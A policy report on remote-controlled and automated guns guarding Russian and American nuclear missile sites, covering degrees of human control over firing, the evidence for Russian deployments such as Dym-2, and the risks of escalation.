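# Armed Ground Robots Guarding Nuclear Missile Sites: Escalation Risks and Human Control

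## How missile bases are guarded and what human control means

In this report, a guard robot is an armed, uncrewed ground machine that protects a site. Some are vehicles that patrol. Others are guns on fixed mounts, with cameras and other sensors, that a soldier can aim and fire from a room some distance away. Russia is putting the fixed kind around its nuclear missiles. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that each underground missile complex is receiving a new perimeter defence system with remote-controlled machine guns and automated grenade launchers. Rival states have more reason to care about these guns than about similar ones at a fuel dump, because the missiles they protect can reach another continent in about half an hour.

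### Missiles, silos and the distances between them

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based nuclear missile with a range above 5,500 km. Its rocket motors burn for the first part of the flight, and it then flies unpowered under gravity. ICBMs are part of a state's strategic forces, meaning all its long-range nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and bombers, and the units and communications that operate them.

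A state can base an ICBM in a silo or on a mobile launcher. A silo is a hardened underground launcher for one missile. It cannot move, and satellites can photograph it, so the missile's safety depends on the silo's concrete and on how many other silos an attacker would have to hit. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires one missile, and it survives by moving and hiding.

The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles only in silos. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with a single warhead, and 450 silos. The Air Force keeps the 50 empty silos "warm", meaning maintained so that they can be loaded again, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that loading them would probably take several years. The three bases that run the force are in Wyoming, Montana and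 North Dakota, and the Wyoming base also has silos in Nebraska and Colorado.

Russia uses both methods. Its Strategic Missile Forces (often translated as Strategic Rocket Forces) have about 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs, by the same researchers' 2026 estimate. The entries in their table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) add up to 126 missiles in silos and 198 on mobile launchers. A total of 327 also appears because it includes three launchers that carry equipment for transmitting launch codes instead of a warhead. The Russian figures are less certain than the American ones because they rest on satellite images and official statements, and Russia has released no treaty data on its launchers since September 2022.

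The Air Force kept missile silos at least three and a half miles apart so that one explosion could not destroy two, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile National Historic Site*, a history of a Cold War missile field in South Dakota. That field had 150 silos in some 13,500 square miles, an area larger than Maryland. Today's American missiles are spread over 33,600 square miles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Twentieth Air Force*, or about 75 square miles per silo.

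The silos are normally unstaffed. A launch crew of two officers per shift works in an underground launch control centre, which is connected to the missiles by hardened cables. There is one centre for every ten silos, or 45 across the force. Because the silos are miles apart, most must be a long drive from the nearest person on duty. This spacing protects the missiles from a nuclear warhead but makes them harder to guard against someone on foot, which is much of the appeal of a guard robot.

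### Detect, assess, delay, respond

Guarding a fixed site is mostly a problem of time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the usual scheme in a handbook for civil nuclear sites. Sensors or guards must detect an intruder, and something must delay the intruder long enough for a force to interrupt the attempt and defeat it. Detection is complete only when someone has worked out what caused the alarm. That judgement matters so much for armed machines that it is better to treat it as a separate step, called assessment. The handbook deals with reactors and fuel stores, but the same logic holds for a silo. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on the care of American nuclear weapons, has a similar sequence of deter, detect, delay, deny and defeat.

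All barriers give way eventually, and the IAEA notes that only delay after the first detection helps the defenders. From the first alarm, the barriers must hold for longer than it takes to assess the alarm and get guards to the spot. Designers can add barriers, detect the intruder earlier, or speed up the assessment and the guards' response.

In an American missile field, the last two intervals involve a lot of driving. The launch crew monitors the alarms of its ten silos, which may go off for any intruder, "whether it be a bird or human", as Air Force Global Strike Command puts it. An alarm with a real but harmless cause, such as a bird, is called a nuisance alarm. According to Cole's *Missile Security*, an Air Force account from March 2025, the crew passes the alert to a security controller, who sends a team from the missile alert facility, the surface building where the guards live during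 their week in the field. The team drives to the silo, secures the perimeter and resets the alarm. Helicopters shorten the trip when speed matters. Wilson (2025), in *Defensor Fortis*, reports that the guards at the North Dakota base, who cover 8,500 square miles, rely on a helicopter squadron for quick transport, a view from above and fire support.

A machine can take over some of the work at each step, but what it replaces differs greatly between steps. Detection has been largely automatic for decades, and a patrol robot only moves the sensors around. For assessment, a robot's camera can show the controller within seconds that a bird set off the alarm, which saves a team the trip. The controller still makes the judgment, but remotely. If software classifies the figure on the screen as an animal, a farmer or an attacker, it takes over part of that judgment.

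Fences, doors and concrete usually provide the delay, but guards can add to it, and so could a vehicle that blocks a road or a gun that makes an intruder take cover. In the response, the robot replaces the guard's rifle. American policy leaves some room for this, since the Department of Defense states that the means of denying an attacker an advantage can include technologies with "incapacitating or lethal capacity", within the rules on the use of force. A gun already in place at a remote silo eliminates the travel time of the first armed response. But it also allows force to be used before anyone has looked closely at the person it is aimed at, whereas a team in a truck assesses the situation partly by going to the site.

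Patrol vehicles and fixed guns pose different engineering problems. *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides an uncrewed ground vehicle into a body with its power supply and sensors, a payload (which may be a weapon), and a remote-control system with an operator connected by a communications link. Such vehicles have trouble with mud, dust, rough ground and obstacles. A fixed gun avoids these problems. It can also draw power from the site and, in principle, receive commands through a buried cable, while a vehicle needs radio. But a fixed gun covers only the ground in front of it, whereas a vehicle can move to inspect areas hidden from view.

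Reports of "autonomous" robots often treat driving without a person and shooting without a person as one ability, but they are separate. UNIDIR uses "autonomy" for navigation and object recognition, and excludes the firing of weapons. A vehicle that finds its own way round a perimeter may carry a gun that only a human can fire, while a gun fixed to a post may be able to fire by itself.

### One intruder, four degrees of control

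Suppose a man is standing at the outer fence of a silo at two in the morning, holding what could be a rifle or a fishing rod. A fixed gun covers that stretch of fence, and a soldier is sitting at a screen several miles away.

Under remote control, the soldier makes every judgement, and the robot supplies only the camera and the gun. She finds the man on the camera, aims the gun at him, judges what the object is and decides whether to fire. The robot does not fire if she does nothing.

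With a human in the loop, the machine may find and track a target but cannot fire until a person approves that shot. For example, software might detect a man in the dark, draw a box around him on the screen and keep the gun pointed at him as he walks. If the soldier at the screen does nothing, the gun does not fire. But the software changes her task slightly, because she starts with a figure it has already marked as a target and has to decide whether to disagree.

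With a human on the loop, the machine can fire by itself while the soldier watches and can stop it. Once the man meets conditions that somebody set earlier, such as crossing a line or ignoring a recorded warning, the gun fires unless she intervenes. He is shot if she is on the telephone, if the picture has frozen, or if she needs ten seconds to recognise a fishing rod and the system allows her five. This is the largest step on the scale because the soldier's inaction no longer protects the man and instead lets the gun fire.

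The last degree is unsupervised firing, in which nobody is watching or nobody can stop the gun. People make all their decisions beforehand, choosing the zone, the conditions for firing and when to switch the system on, without knowing about the particular person the gun would fire at.

The terms that manufacturers and defence ministries use do not map neatly onto these four degrees of control. An "automatic mode" may mean that the gun tracks automatically and waits for approval to fire, or that it fires automatically. Similarly, calling the grenade launchers at Russian silos "automated" does not settle whether a person approves each shot. Photographs would not help much either, because the same gun could offer several of these settings in its software, and switching between them might leave no visible trace.

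### Guarding a missile and launching it

All four degrees concern the robot's gun, not the missile it guards. Guarding a missile and launching it are separate functions with separate chains of command.

In the United States, the order to launch comes from the President, through communications that reach each launch crew directly. The guards are organised separately from the launch crews. At the Montana base, Malmstrom Air Force Base's *341st Missile Wing* lists separate operations and security forces groups within the wing. In Wilson's report, the commander of the security group in North Dakota describes its mission as securing the sites and defeating anyone who tries to gain access to them. A guard who fires on an intruder acts under rules on the use of force and does not wait for an order from the President. Those rules serve a Department of Defense standard that requires guards to deny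 unauthorised access to a nuclear weapon and, if that fails, to "take any and all actions necessary" to regain control of it.

Less is publicly known about the Russian arrangements, but launch authority there is also held far above the guards at a missile base. Kristensen and colleagues report that only three people are believed to hold the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use: President Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. An order from Putin needs the signature of one of the other two.

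The chains of command for guarding and launching the missiles are connected. Both American groups report to the same wing commander, and the launch crew is the first to hear a silo's intruder alarm, so the officers who would carry out a launch order also learn early that something is moving at the fence. The groups share this information, but neither has authority over the other's function. A guard gun that malfunctions can kill people, but it has no part in the launch procedure. Any nuclear danger it creates would come through people who hear of the shooting and draw conclusions from it.

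### Why a gunfight at a silo is different

Shooting at the fence of a Russian or American missile silo may look like the start of an attempt to disarm the state before it can retaliate. The silo holds a missile that can launch within minutes and is part of the state's means of striking back after a nuclear attack. An armed attack on an ordinary ammunition depot threatens only some ammunition, and there is time to find out who the attackers were. Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives grounds for seeing an attack on a silo this way. Kristensen and colleagues report that the 2024 version includes, among the conditions for possible nuclear use, an adversary's actions against critically important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. They add that it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match. A raid on one silo could not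 disarm Russia, which has 126 silos as well as mobile launchers and submarines. The worry is that leaders could misread a raid in its first minutes, when nobody can yet be sure that only one site is under attack, or during a crisis, when they already half expect an attack.

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. The second requirement is the fragile one in such a crisis, because a state with nothing to gain from a first strike may still come to believe that its rival is about to launch one.

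A guard robot could disturb that condition in two ways. The first is accidental escalation, in which a conflict grows because of an act nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot. For example, the gun at the fence might kill the man with the fishing rod during a tense week, and if he turned out to be a foreign citizen, his government might not believe it was a mistake. The second is inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately and the other sees the act as more threatening than it was meant to be. For example, a base commander worried about saboteurs might switch every gun on the perimeter to automatic firing and pull the human patrols back out of the way. The rival's analysts would notice that the patrols had gone and have to guess why the base had moved its people under cover.

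## What Russia has announced, tested and installed

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether commanders can switch any gun at a Russian silo to automatic firing. Russian sources describe a patrol vehicle, which the Strategic Missile Forces promised in 2014, and a fixed gun that sits in a concrete well near a silo and rises to fire. Officials made bigger promises about the vehicle, but Russia appears to have put the fixed gun into use instead.

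### Official statements, 2014 to 2016

In April 2014 the Strategic Missile Forces began testing the vehicle. They said it weighed 900 kg, carried a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun, could reach 45 km/h, and could fight for up to ten hours or stay on standby for up to a week. The standby time is probably the more useful figure for judging a guard, since guards spend nearly all their time waiting. That summer Dmitry Andreyev, a Defence Ministry spokesman, told journalists that the ministry expected to have such robots at its ICBM launch sites by 2020. The Moscow Times reported that he called the machine a "remote-controlled firing system" and said a branch of the missile forces' academy would begin training robot operators in 2015, but gave few other details.

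Andreyev also said that the tests would be over by the end of 2014, but in January 2015 he was still describing preparations. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Battle Robots Near Testing for Military Use* (2015), the coming trials in the Astrakhan region of southern Russia would cover stationary as well as mobile systems.

A mobile robot appears again in a ministry statement published by the state news agency TASS in March 2016. The Irkutsk missile unit in Siberia was to start field-testing the robot during an upcoming exercise with some 4,000 people and 400 pieces of equipment. The statement gives no weight or speed, so this may not be the 2014 machine, and its list of duties was longer. Besides patrolling sensitive sites alongside automated security systems, the robot was supposed to scout, destroy moving targets and support troops with its fire. The ministry wanted to test whether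 the robot's gun mount could track drones, and said the robot could eliminate targets "in the automatic and semi-automatic mode".

The latest official statement about a vehicle seems to date from October 2016, when Evgeny Shchelkanov, the missile forces' head of combat training, told Interfax that the forces had finished testing a protection system that year. He described it as "a small tractor" with machine guns and an automatic grenade launcher, hard to see and able to detect targets in the dark. The headline and first sentence of The Moscow Times' *Russian Rocket Troops Get Heavily Armed Robot* present this as an acquisition, but Shchelkanov's quoted words mention only a completed test. The 2014 figures do not mention a grenade launcher, so officials may have been talking about two or even three different vehicles over those years.

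In the same year the ministry announced that a fixed gun, which it called a "robotized guarding system" for stationary facilities, had passed military tests with the missile formation at Kozelsk, south-west of Moscow. According to Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016), an operator guides the gun remotely, using its cameras and radar. It fires bullets and grenades to a maximum range of 400 m and can be ready in under 30 seconds. In the trial it defended a silo launch site against soldiers playing saboteurs, and the ministry was pleased with the result.

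*Russia's Unmanned Missile Silo Sentry Is Right out of the Game "Contra"*, an article on the American defence news site The War Zone, describes the gun, which sits inside a concrete cylinder under a large hinged lid and pops up when someone activates it. Its designer, Dmitry Perminov, claimed that the radar could detect a person about four and a half miles (7 km) away and a car at up to seven miles (11 km). Terrain would change those distances a great deal, as the article points out. If they are roughly right for open ground, someone walking straight towards the gun from the edge of the radar's coverage would take more than an hour to come within 400 m of it, giving an operator time to look at the person through the camera, telephone somebody, or send a patrol.

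Perminov said that during the tests the system recorded a man sawing through an electric cable, and that a team went out and caught him in the act. He told the story to advertise the system to other customers, such as oil companies with pipelines to protect. It is the only encounter with a real intruder in any of these accounts, and the machine's role was limited to recording video, with people making the arrest.

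### Satellite images and leaked building plans

All of these claims come from the Russian military or the gun's designer. The first independent evidence is a set of satellite images of the Kozelsk missile field from June 2018. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists was using them to track the replacement of old missiles there when he noticed new gun turrets at a launch control centre and two silos. Not all of the turrets were finished.

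The missile forces had tested their pop-up gun at Kozelsk about two years earlier, so the place and date fit the ministry's announcement. The turrets are probably connected to that gun, but Kristensen did not say what weapons they would hold or whether a person would sit inside.

A second body of evidence came in May 2025 from the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, which had collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents, including hundreds of building plans for two missile bases near the town of Yasny. Officials had attached the plans to public tenders, some as late as mid-2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in 'Unprecedented' Security Breach*. The Defence Ministry did not respond to the journalists.

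Several accounts of the investigation mention remote-controlled machine guns and grenade launchers, but they disagree about the source of this information, which weakens them as documentary proof that the guns exist and that people fire them from a distance. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's underground nuclear missile sites mapped in leak* lists "remote-controlled weapons systems" among the contents of the blueprints. Sandboxx's *Russian nuclear bases exposed in enormous intelligence leak* attributes the guns to satellite imagery and only the interiors to the blueprints. A Radio Liberty summary, which the Belarusian site Charter 97 republished as *Journalists Have Gained Access To Secret Plans For Russian Nuclear Military Bases*, mentions the guns when describing the sites from outside, then presents the interior plans as the new discovery. *Behind closed blast doors*, a longer summary by Meduza,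 a Russian news outlet in exile, describes the fences, sensors and alarms in some detail but doesn't mention guns.

Sandboxx's account must be incomplete, because a satellite image cannot show that a gun is remotely controlled. The journalists most likely included the guns as background that specialists already accepted. One specialist they interviewed was Kristensen, whose team relies on Russian sources in reporting remote-controlled guns at the silos. If that is how the guns got into the 2025 investigation, then the investigation and the team's 2026 survey should count as a single piece of evidence. Kristensen and colleagues warn in the survey that reports on Russian forces can cite one another in a circle until an estimate looks better supported than it is.

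### Dym-2 and its 80 barrels

The same survey calls the new perimeter system Dym-2 (*dym* is Russian for smoke). It cites a 2018 video and a 2021 item in *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the Defence Ministry's newspaper, for the claim that each silo complex is receiving one. It also cites the 2021 item for remarks that Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the missile forces, made that December, so the item is probably his annual end-of-year interview. That makes it the closest thing to an official source for Dym-2.

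Nearly all the technical detail now in circulation comes from Alexander Rogatkin, a Russian war correspondent who published a video and a description on his Telegram channel in June 2026. Russian news sites copied them, and www1.ru's *80-barrel machine gun complex for RSF positions protection shown* (2026) has the fullest list. The weapon has eight blocks of ten 5.45 mm barrels, the same calibre as a standard Russian assault rifle. It normally fires in volleys of ten but also has a single-shot mode. It can hit an intruder at up to 150 m, even one in body armour. When idle, it stays hidden in a protected concrete well. One operator can control up to 16 modules, and Lenta.ru adds that the operator can be up to 5 km away.

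The module also carries infrared lights for night work, loudspeakers for warning trespassers to stop before anyone shoots, and a recorder that logs events and the operator's actions. Recording the operator's actions makes sense only if the designers expected an operator to do things that someone might later want to review. The recorder is some evidence that a person normally runs the gun, but it does not show that the gun cannot fire without one.

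The short range leaves little time for any such warning. A running person covers 150 m in about half a minute. Unless other sensors have detected the intruder much earlier, the operator has only that long to switch to the right module, look at the picture, give a warning and judge the response.

Lenta.ru and Vesti, the news site of Russia's state broadcaster, both credit Rogatkin's post for these details, and neither quotes the ministry or a manufacturer. Vesti's short report also cites Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, as saying that a different anti-drone system is already on duty at energy sites. Its editors therefore had a company statement for that system but apparently none for Dym-2. The claims' appearance in a state outlet suggests that nobody in authority minded them, but it doesn't confirm them.

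According to Lenta.ru, Rogatkin asked why Russia was not using these modules to protect its oil refineries, and said that one could turn an enemy drone into a colander. He was arguing for their use, so his drone claim needs more caution than the number of barrels, which viewers can check against his video. None of the reports describes a test against a drone.

The sources may also be describing different weapons. The survey by Kristensen and colleagues counts grenade launchers as part of Dym-2, while Rogatkin's module has only rifle-calibre barrels. The gun at Kozelsk fired grenades and reached 400 m, well over twice the module's range. Dym-2 may be the name of a whole perimeter system that includes the 80-barrel module, or the Kozelsk gun and the module may be separate products that both use a concrete well. The War Zone's description of the Kozelsk weapons cannot settle the question because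 it relies on pictures of a mock-up.

### What "automatic" means for each machine

"Automatic" and "semi-automatic" are also ordinary terms for firearms. A semi-automatic rifle fires one shot for each pull of the trigger, and an automatic one keeps firing while the trigger is held. The words may mean only this when they describe a remote gun, so an official's "automatic mode" could refer to continuous fire, as well as to automatic tracking or the gun firing by itself.

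For the Kozelsk gun, "automatic" is most naturally read in the firearms sense, as describing the rate of fire. Army Recognition writes that the system can "fire bullets and grenades" in both modes, and says in the same passage that an operator guides and controls it. Those statements don't conflict if "automatic" has this meaning. The War Zone similarly judges the system to be a remote-controlled gun, with a person working the joystick and pressing the trigger, and remarks that Russia likes to call any weapon a robot if no human is touching it.

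Perminov gives a more specific account, in which the cameras turn towards whatever the radar detects and a person can identify the target visually before the decision to engage. The machine does some of the finding and pointing, and a person decides whether to engage. This is closer to a human in the loop than to plain remote control, although The War Zone uses both terms for it. His account is fairly good evidence because it comes from the designer, but it describes how he meant people to use the gun in 2016. Guns that Russia has installed since then could be set differently.

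The patrol vehicle is harder to classify. According to the TASS report, the robot itself eliminates targets in automatic and semi-automatic mode, with no mention of bullets or grenades. Read literally, this describes what the whole machine can do, but it could equally be a loose English translation of the stock phrase the ministry used for the Kozelsk gun. Other official remarks are more consistent with remote control. Andreyev used that term in 2014 and announced a training course for operators, which suggests that the machine needs them. Shchelkanov said his tractor "knows how to detect targets". Officials have thus described automatic detection and remote firing in these vehicles, but have never plainly described automatic firing.

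Lenta.ru and Vesti both report that Dym-2 can work either under an operator's control or automatically. Here "automatically" is the alternative to having an operator, so it cannot refer to the rate of fire. This is the strongest hint in the Russian material that a gun at a nuclear missile site might fire without a person's approval, but it also has the weakest source, a journalist's Telegram post that the two newsrooms paraphrased. Even if the reports are accurate, the phrase could describe a module that keeps watch, tracks and plays its recorded warning on its own but still needs a person to fire. A longer description on www1.ru, detailed enough to cover the loudspeakers, mentions control by an operator and does not say that the gun can work without one.

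The number of modules per operator makes the claim of automatic operation somewhat plausible. The War Zone noted of the Kozelsk system that one person can aim only one gun at a time, so a designer who assigns 16 modules to each operator has a motive to leave more of the work to software. But that motive doesn't show that the system is automatic, and one guard commonly watches several fixed cameras in ordinary security.

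Newer Russian products will not make the vocabulary any clearer. In November 2026 the state outlet Sputnik reported on an anti-drone gun under the headline *Russia Rolls Out New AI-Powered Anti-Drone Weapon*. The gun is built around a remote-controlled weapon station, originally designed for ships, with a 12.7 mm machine gun. Sputnik presents it as a defence against drones, not as a guard for missile silos. It could accurately be called both "AI-powered" and "remote-controlled" if the software finds the targets and a person shoots at them. The weapon also shows that Russian industry is now pairing such software with the kind of remote mount that would suit a silo.

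### Which machines are on duty

Press reports on these systems often do not distinguish between an announcement, a successful trial, a photograph and a weapon in daily use, so the table separates them. It includes the Typhoon-M, an anti-sabotage vehicle with a human crew, because reports about robots in the missile forces sometimes mention it.

| Machine | Official announcement | Trials | Outside observation | Evidence of service |
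|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot | 2014, with deployment by 2020 | 2014 to 2016, by official accounts | No known sighting at a base | None found |
| Kozelsk pop-up gun | 2016 | 2016, by official accounts | New turrets in 2018 satellite images, type unknown | Likely, but indirect |
| Dym-2 | Probably 2021, in the ministry's newspaper | No public account | Rogatkin's video, June 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues report installation under way |
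| Typhoon-M (crewed) | Prototype delivered in 2013 | Development complete by January 2017 | Moscow parade, May 2017 | 14 vehicles delivered in 2016 |

There is good evidence that Russia has installed at least some of the fixed guns. The ministry tested one at Kozelsk, turrets then went up there, the ministry's newspaper seems to have discussed the system, and a journalist filmed a module. No single item would be enough, but it is hard to think of another explanation for all four. Nobody outside the Russian military has published a count, though, and the evidence does not show that every one of Russia's 126 occupied silos has such a gun.

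The guns appear to be installed as part of a general rebuilding of the silos, which is running late. In December 2025 Karakaev announced that crews had loaded the last of the new Yars missiles at Kozelsk, "bringing this momentous event to a close". Satellite images from March 2026 showed that construction had not begun on two silos there, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Karakaev also said that a regiment at Tatishchevo, another missile field, had gone on duty with the new missile. Images from February 2026 showed builders starting work on five of its silos, with completion still several years away. If the new guns come with the rebuilt silos, many sites must still lack them. Announcements about the robots also call for caution, since the missile forces have described unfinished work as complete and have been no more careful about dates for their robots.

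Much less is publicly known about the patrol robot. The 2020 deadline passed with no known announcement that the vehicles had arrived. No delivery has been reported, no unit is known to operate them, and no confirmed photograph shows one guarding a base. Nuclear security is secretive, so this lack of evidence counts for little, and Russia could in principle have fielded the vehicles quietly. But the ministry publicized them from 2014 to 2016 and would have had good reason to announce a success.

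The Typhoon-M is an example of how the missile forces publicize a vehicle that has entered service. They received a prototype in 2013. According to Shephard Media's *Russia protects strategic missiles*, the ministry announced in January 2017 that development was complete, that units with mobile Yars missiles had received 14 vehicles in 2016, and that 12 more would follow in 2017. The War Zone's *Russia’s “Counter-Sabotage Vehicle” Guards the Country’s Mobile ICBMs* adds that the missile forces bought a simulator to train crews, and that guards must practise setting up their equipment around a mock missile position before they qualify on the vehicle. Some of the vehicles drove through Moscow in the Victory Day parade. For the patrol robot, the closest equivalent to these steps is Andreyev's plan to train operators.

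According to The War Zone, the missile forces were testing an uncrewed vehicle in 2013 to clear mines from the path of mobile launchers. Four years later, the site could not confirm whether they had ever bought any, so the vehicle may have had the same outcome as the patrol robot.

In April 2026 the ministry described manoeuvres in Siberia in which mobile Yars units practised moving, hiding and defending themselves, above all against drones. Army aircraft and several types of drone searched for mock saboteurs and found them well before the missile columns arrived, according to Topwar.ru's *«Ярс» учится выживать* ("Yars learns to survive"). The report mentions guard units but no armed ground robot. Ten years earlier, the ministry had promoted its robot for finding saboteurs around mobile launchers, among other jobs, but in this account aircraft and drones did that work. This adds only a little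 evidence, because it was one exercise and the press release may not have listed everything that took part.

The uncrewed part of the Typhoon-M is also a drone. The vehicle is an eight-wheeled armoured personnel carrier with a ground radar, night-vision equipment and a small surveillance drone. A soldier has to climb out to launch the drone from a rail. The crew can operate the 7.62 mm machine gun in the remote roof turret from under armour, but they are on site and a few feet from the gun.

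## Why states might use armed guard robots, and what others have chosen

Russian officials have described in some detail what the guns at their missile sites can do, but they have said much less about why they want them. American officials have spoken more openly about why the United States put remote-controlled machine guns at several of its nuclear sites in the 2000s and 2010s. The people who ran those guns explained their purpose in press releases and base newspapers. All the guns they described guarded compact sites such as weapons plants and storage areas, not silos. That difference helps in testing the reasons, because a good argument for putting a gun at a Russian silo should also have appealed to the US Air Force.

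### Too much ground for the guards

The most obvious reason to use armed guard robots is the size of the area to be guarded. Before 2010, about 700 airmen guarded the 8,500-square-mile missile field around Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Filling one post round the clock takes about five people, allowing for sleep, leave and training, so 700 people can fill at most 140 posts, or about one for every 60 square miles.

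The War Zone was mostly unimpressed by the pop-up gun at Kozelsk, but it grants that a central control room would help a force that has to move people between distant silos. Its main objection is that one person can control only one gun at a time, so a remote gun needs as many people in a fight as a rifle does. Remote guns can therefore reduce staffing only if each operator covers several guns. One operator can cover a group of silos if alarms come one at a time, because switching between screens is much faster than driving. But if attackers reach four silos at once, the defenders need four operators to use the guns at all of them.

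The saving is therefore largest on quiet nights and shrinks in the kind of attack that planners fear most. To keep it during such an attack, a commander would have to let some guns fire without an operator's approval. A shortage of guards is therefore also a reason to move from remote control towards a human on the loop, even if nobody intended that when buying the guns.

American rules reduce the saving further. Sandia National Laboratories' *Remotely controlled guns guarding Y-12 high-security sites* says that each system needs two operators for safety. One Dym-2 operator can reportedly control 16 modules, but only from within 5 km. If Russia spaces its silos as widely as the United States does, one control room could reach a handful of them at most, and the missile forces would still need staff at many points across the field. Dym-2 probably does more to replace sentries around each complex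 than to reduce travel between complexes.

It is also unclear how short of guards either country is. *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), written Senate testimony by the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, put the command's security forces at 95% of their funded strength. Davis was more worried about their rank and experience. A remote gun helps only a little with that, by letting one experienced sergeant watch several places. Strikes can also leave sites short of guards. A U.S. Senate hearing record describes a 44-day guard strike in 2007 at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. The strike arose partly because the government was raising the physical demands on an ageing workforce while cutting its retirement benefits. No official quoted here gave avoiding strikes as a reason for buying armed robots.

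Russia's manpower motive is mostly an inference by analysts. Marcinek and Han (2023), in *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, a RAND Corporation study, conclude that the Russian military wants robots to replace soldiers, not just assist them. They suggest that poor morale and performance in Ukraine may have made replacing soldiers more attractive. They studied the armed forces as a whole, which have lost many men at the front, whereas a missile base deep in Russia has a different manpower problem.

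The nearest thing to an official Russian explanation comes from two researchers at another service, the National Guard, an internal security force that protects important state sites. In *Prospects for the application of robotic complexes (systems) with artificial intelligence*, Breshenkov and Nechayev (2025) expect such robots to reduce the number of troops a task requires, the physical and psychological strain on them, and their losses. One illustration shows a robot patrolling a guarded military site with parked aircraft. They give no figures for these reductions and don't discuss the missile forces.

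### A patrol robot in Nevada

The American government published figures for one guard robot, which was unarmed. In 2004 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the country's warheads, assigned its old test site in Nevada to handle nuclear materials. The site had 120 guards, and nobody had improved its security in ten years. Engineers there chose 22 technologies, including remote gun towers and a patrol robot, according to NNSA's *NTS Security Upgrades in Full Swing*. Stephen Scott, the NNSA engineer who described the plan, mentioned lower costs but said the guards' survival and success were more important.

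The robot, the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS), began work at the end of September 2010. It drove random patrols by itself at up to 20 miles per hour and could run for more than half a day without refuelling. When it came across something, an operator in a command centre looked through its camera and could speak to people through its loudspeaker. The robot was unarmed. The Department of Energy notice *HSS Helps Pioneer “Robot” Patrol Technology* corrected a website's claim that it carried missiles.

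NNSA's *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* (2010) estimated that the site would avoid spending $6 million on cameras, towers, lights and buried cable, and $1 million a year on guards and equipment maintenance. If a guard costs $100,000 a year, $1 million would pay for ten guards, enough to fill two posts round the clock, and part of that money was for maintenance. The robot therefore mainly saved on construction and replaced few people. These figures were forecasts by the agency that had just bought the machine. Robohub's *American nuclear materials storage site guarded by robots* (2014) reported that the robots were still in use over three years later and that the Marines were getting the same type for a base in California, which suggests the users were reasonably satisfied.

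Scott told reporters that on one early patrol the robot found a herd of antelope, classed them as human, drove up and challenged them (SecurityInfoWatch, *Government introduces surveillance robots*, 2010). The mistake was harmless because the robot could only talk.

### Remote guns, but not at the silos

The first remote guns in the American nuclear weapons complex went to Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores bomb-grade uranium. Motors aim a rifle on a mount while a security officer in a control room watches through the mount's cameras. The Department of Energy issued a standard for such weapons, *Safety Functions and Other Features of Remotely Operated Weapon Systems (ROWS)* (2008). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) also planned to use armoured vehicles with remotely operated heavy machine guns at its Nevada site.

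The Air Force followed at F.E. Warren, the Wyoming missile base, in February 2012. Savarese's *Technology advances defense, protects F.E. Warren AFB Airmen* describes six machine guns in armoured housings on a dedicated network. After a sensor raises an alarm, the system requires dual control to activate. A guard then identifies the target on a touch screen and fires by remote control, using something like a video-game controller.

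Much of the time, operators use the guns only for their cameras. Carter's *Always Watching, Always Lethal* quotes an airman at the same base who uses the system's trainer to scan the weapons storage area and follow weapons as they move, without making the guns live. A base could get most of the daily benefit from cameras alone, since the guns are hardly ever useful.

Minot's storage area had the same system by 2016. *Teamwork ensures WSA security* (Hall, 2016) reports that technicians and firearms instructors inspected the gun towers there every 28 days. That is manageable on one base, but inspecting one gun at each of America's 450 silos that often would take nearly 5,900 inspections a year, or 16 a day, many of them at the end of a long drive. The Air Force has not said that this is why its guns stayed in the storage areas, but guns meant to save journeys can also create new ones for inspectors.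 It is also unclear how long the existing guns will stay. Davis testified that new buildings are replacing the old storage areas, and that the one at F.E. Warren is due to be fully operational in late 2026.

The Air Force is replacing its old Huey helicopters with the MH-139 Grey Wolf to move guards through the missile fields faster. The Grey Wolf also flies farther and carries more. Davis reported that the command planned to buy 34 for its bases. Air Force Materiel Command says the helicopter reached initial operational capability, meaning a first unit can use it for real missions, on 10 August 2026. A helicopter brings people who can look at, question and arrest an intruder, and it can go to whichever silo has the problem. But it takes time to arrive, and bad weather can ground it.

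Britain and France have no land-based nuclear missiles, so they have no silo fields to guard. China has land-based missiles, and its new silo fields would make a closer comparison with Russia. The American record does not show whether China, India or Pakistan has put armed robots at its missile sites.

### Guards' lives, tired eyes and disloyal hands

American officials cite the safety of the guards more than any other reason. The sergeant in charge of the guns at F.E. Warren told Savarese that the system could eliminate a threat "without involving any Airman in a firefight". This is plausible, since a person in a control room is safer than one behind a truck door. But the deaths that Davis reported at the missile bases came from driving. Rollovers of armoured Humvees killed three people in 2023 and 2024, and the command responded with a vehicle that has better suspension and a wider view.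 A gun at a silo would prevent such accidents only if it meant fewer trips, and guards would still have to drive out to search the site and reset the alarm.

Steve Scott, a manager at Sandia, argued that an operator out of the line of fire feels less stress and so makes better decisions about when to shoot. If he is right, a remote gun could be safer for the intruder too. Sandia tested the guns with trained operators against mock attackers and modelled their use in a combat simulation. In many of the simulated attacks, the guns improved the operators' accuracy and delayed the attackers, which gave the human response force a better chance of stopping them. This is good evidence that the guns delay attackers, but much weaker evidence that they improve judgement, because the published results don't show how often an operator would shoot someone harmless, such as a lost hiker.

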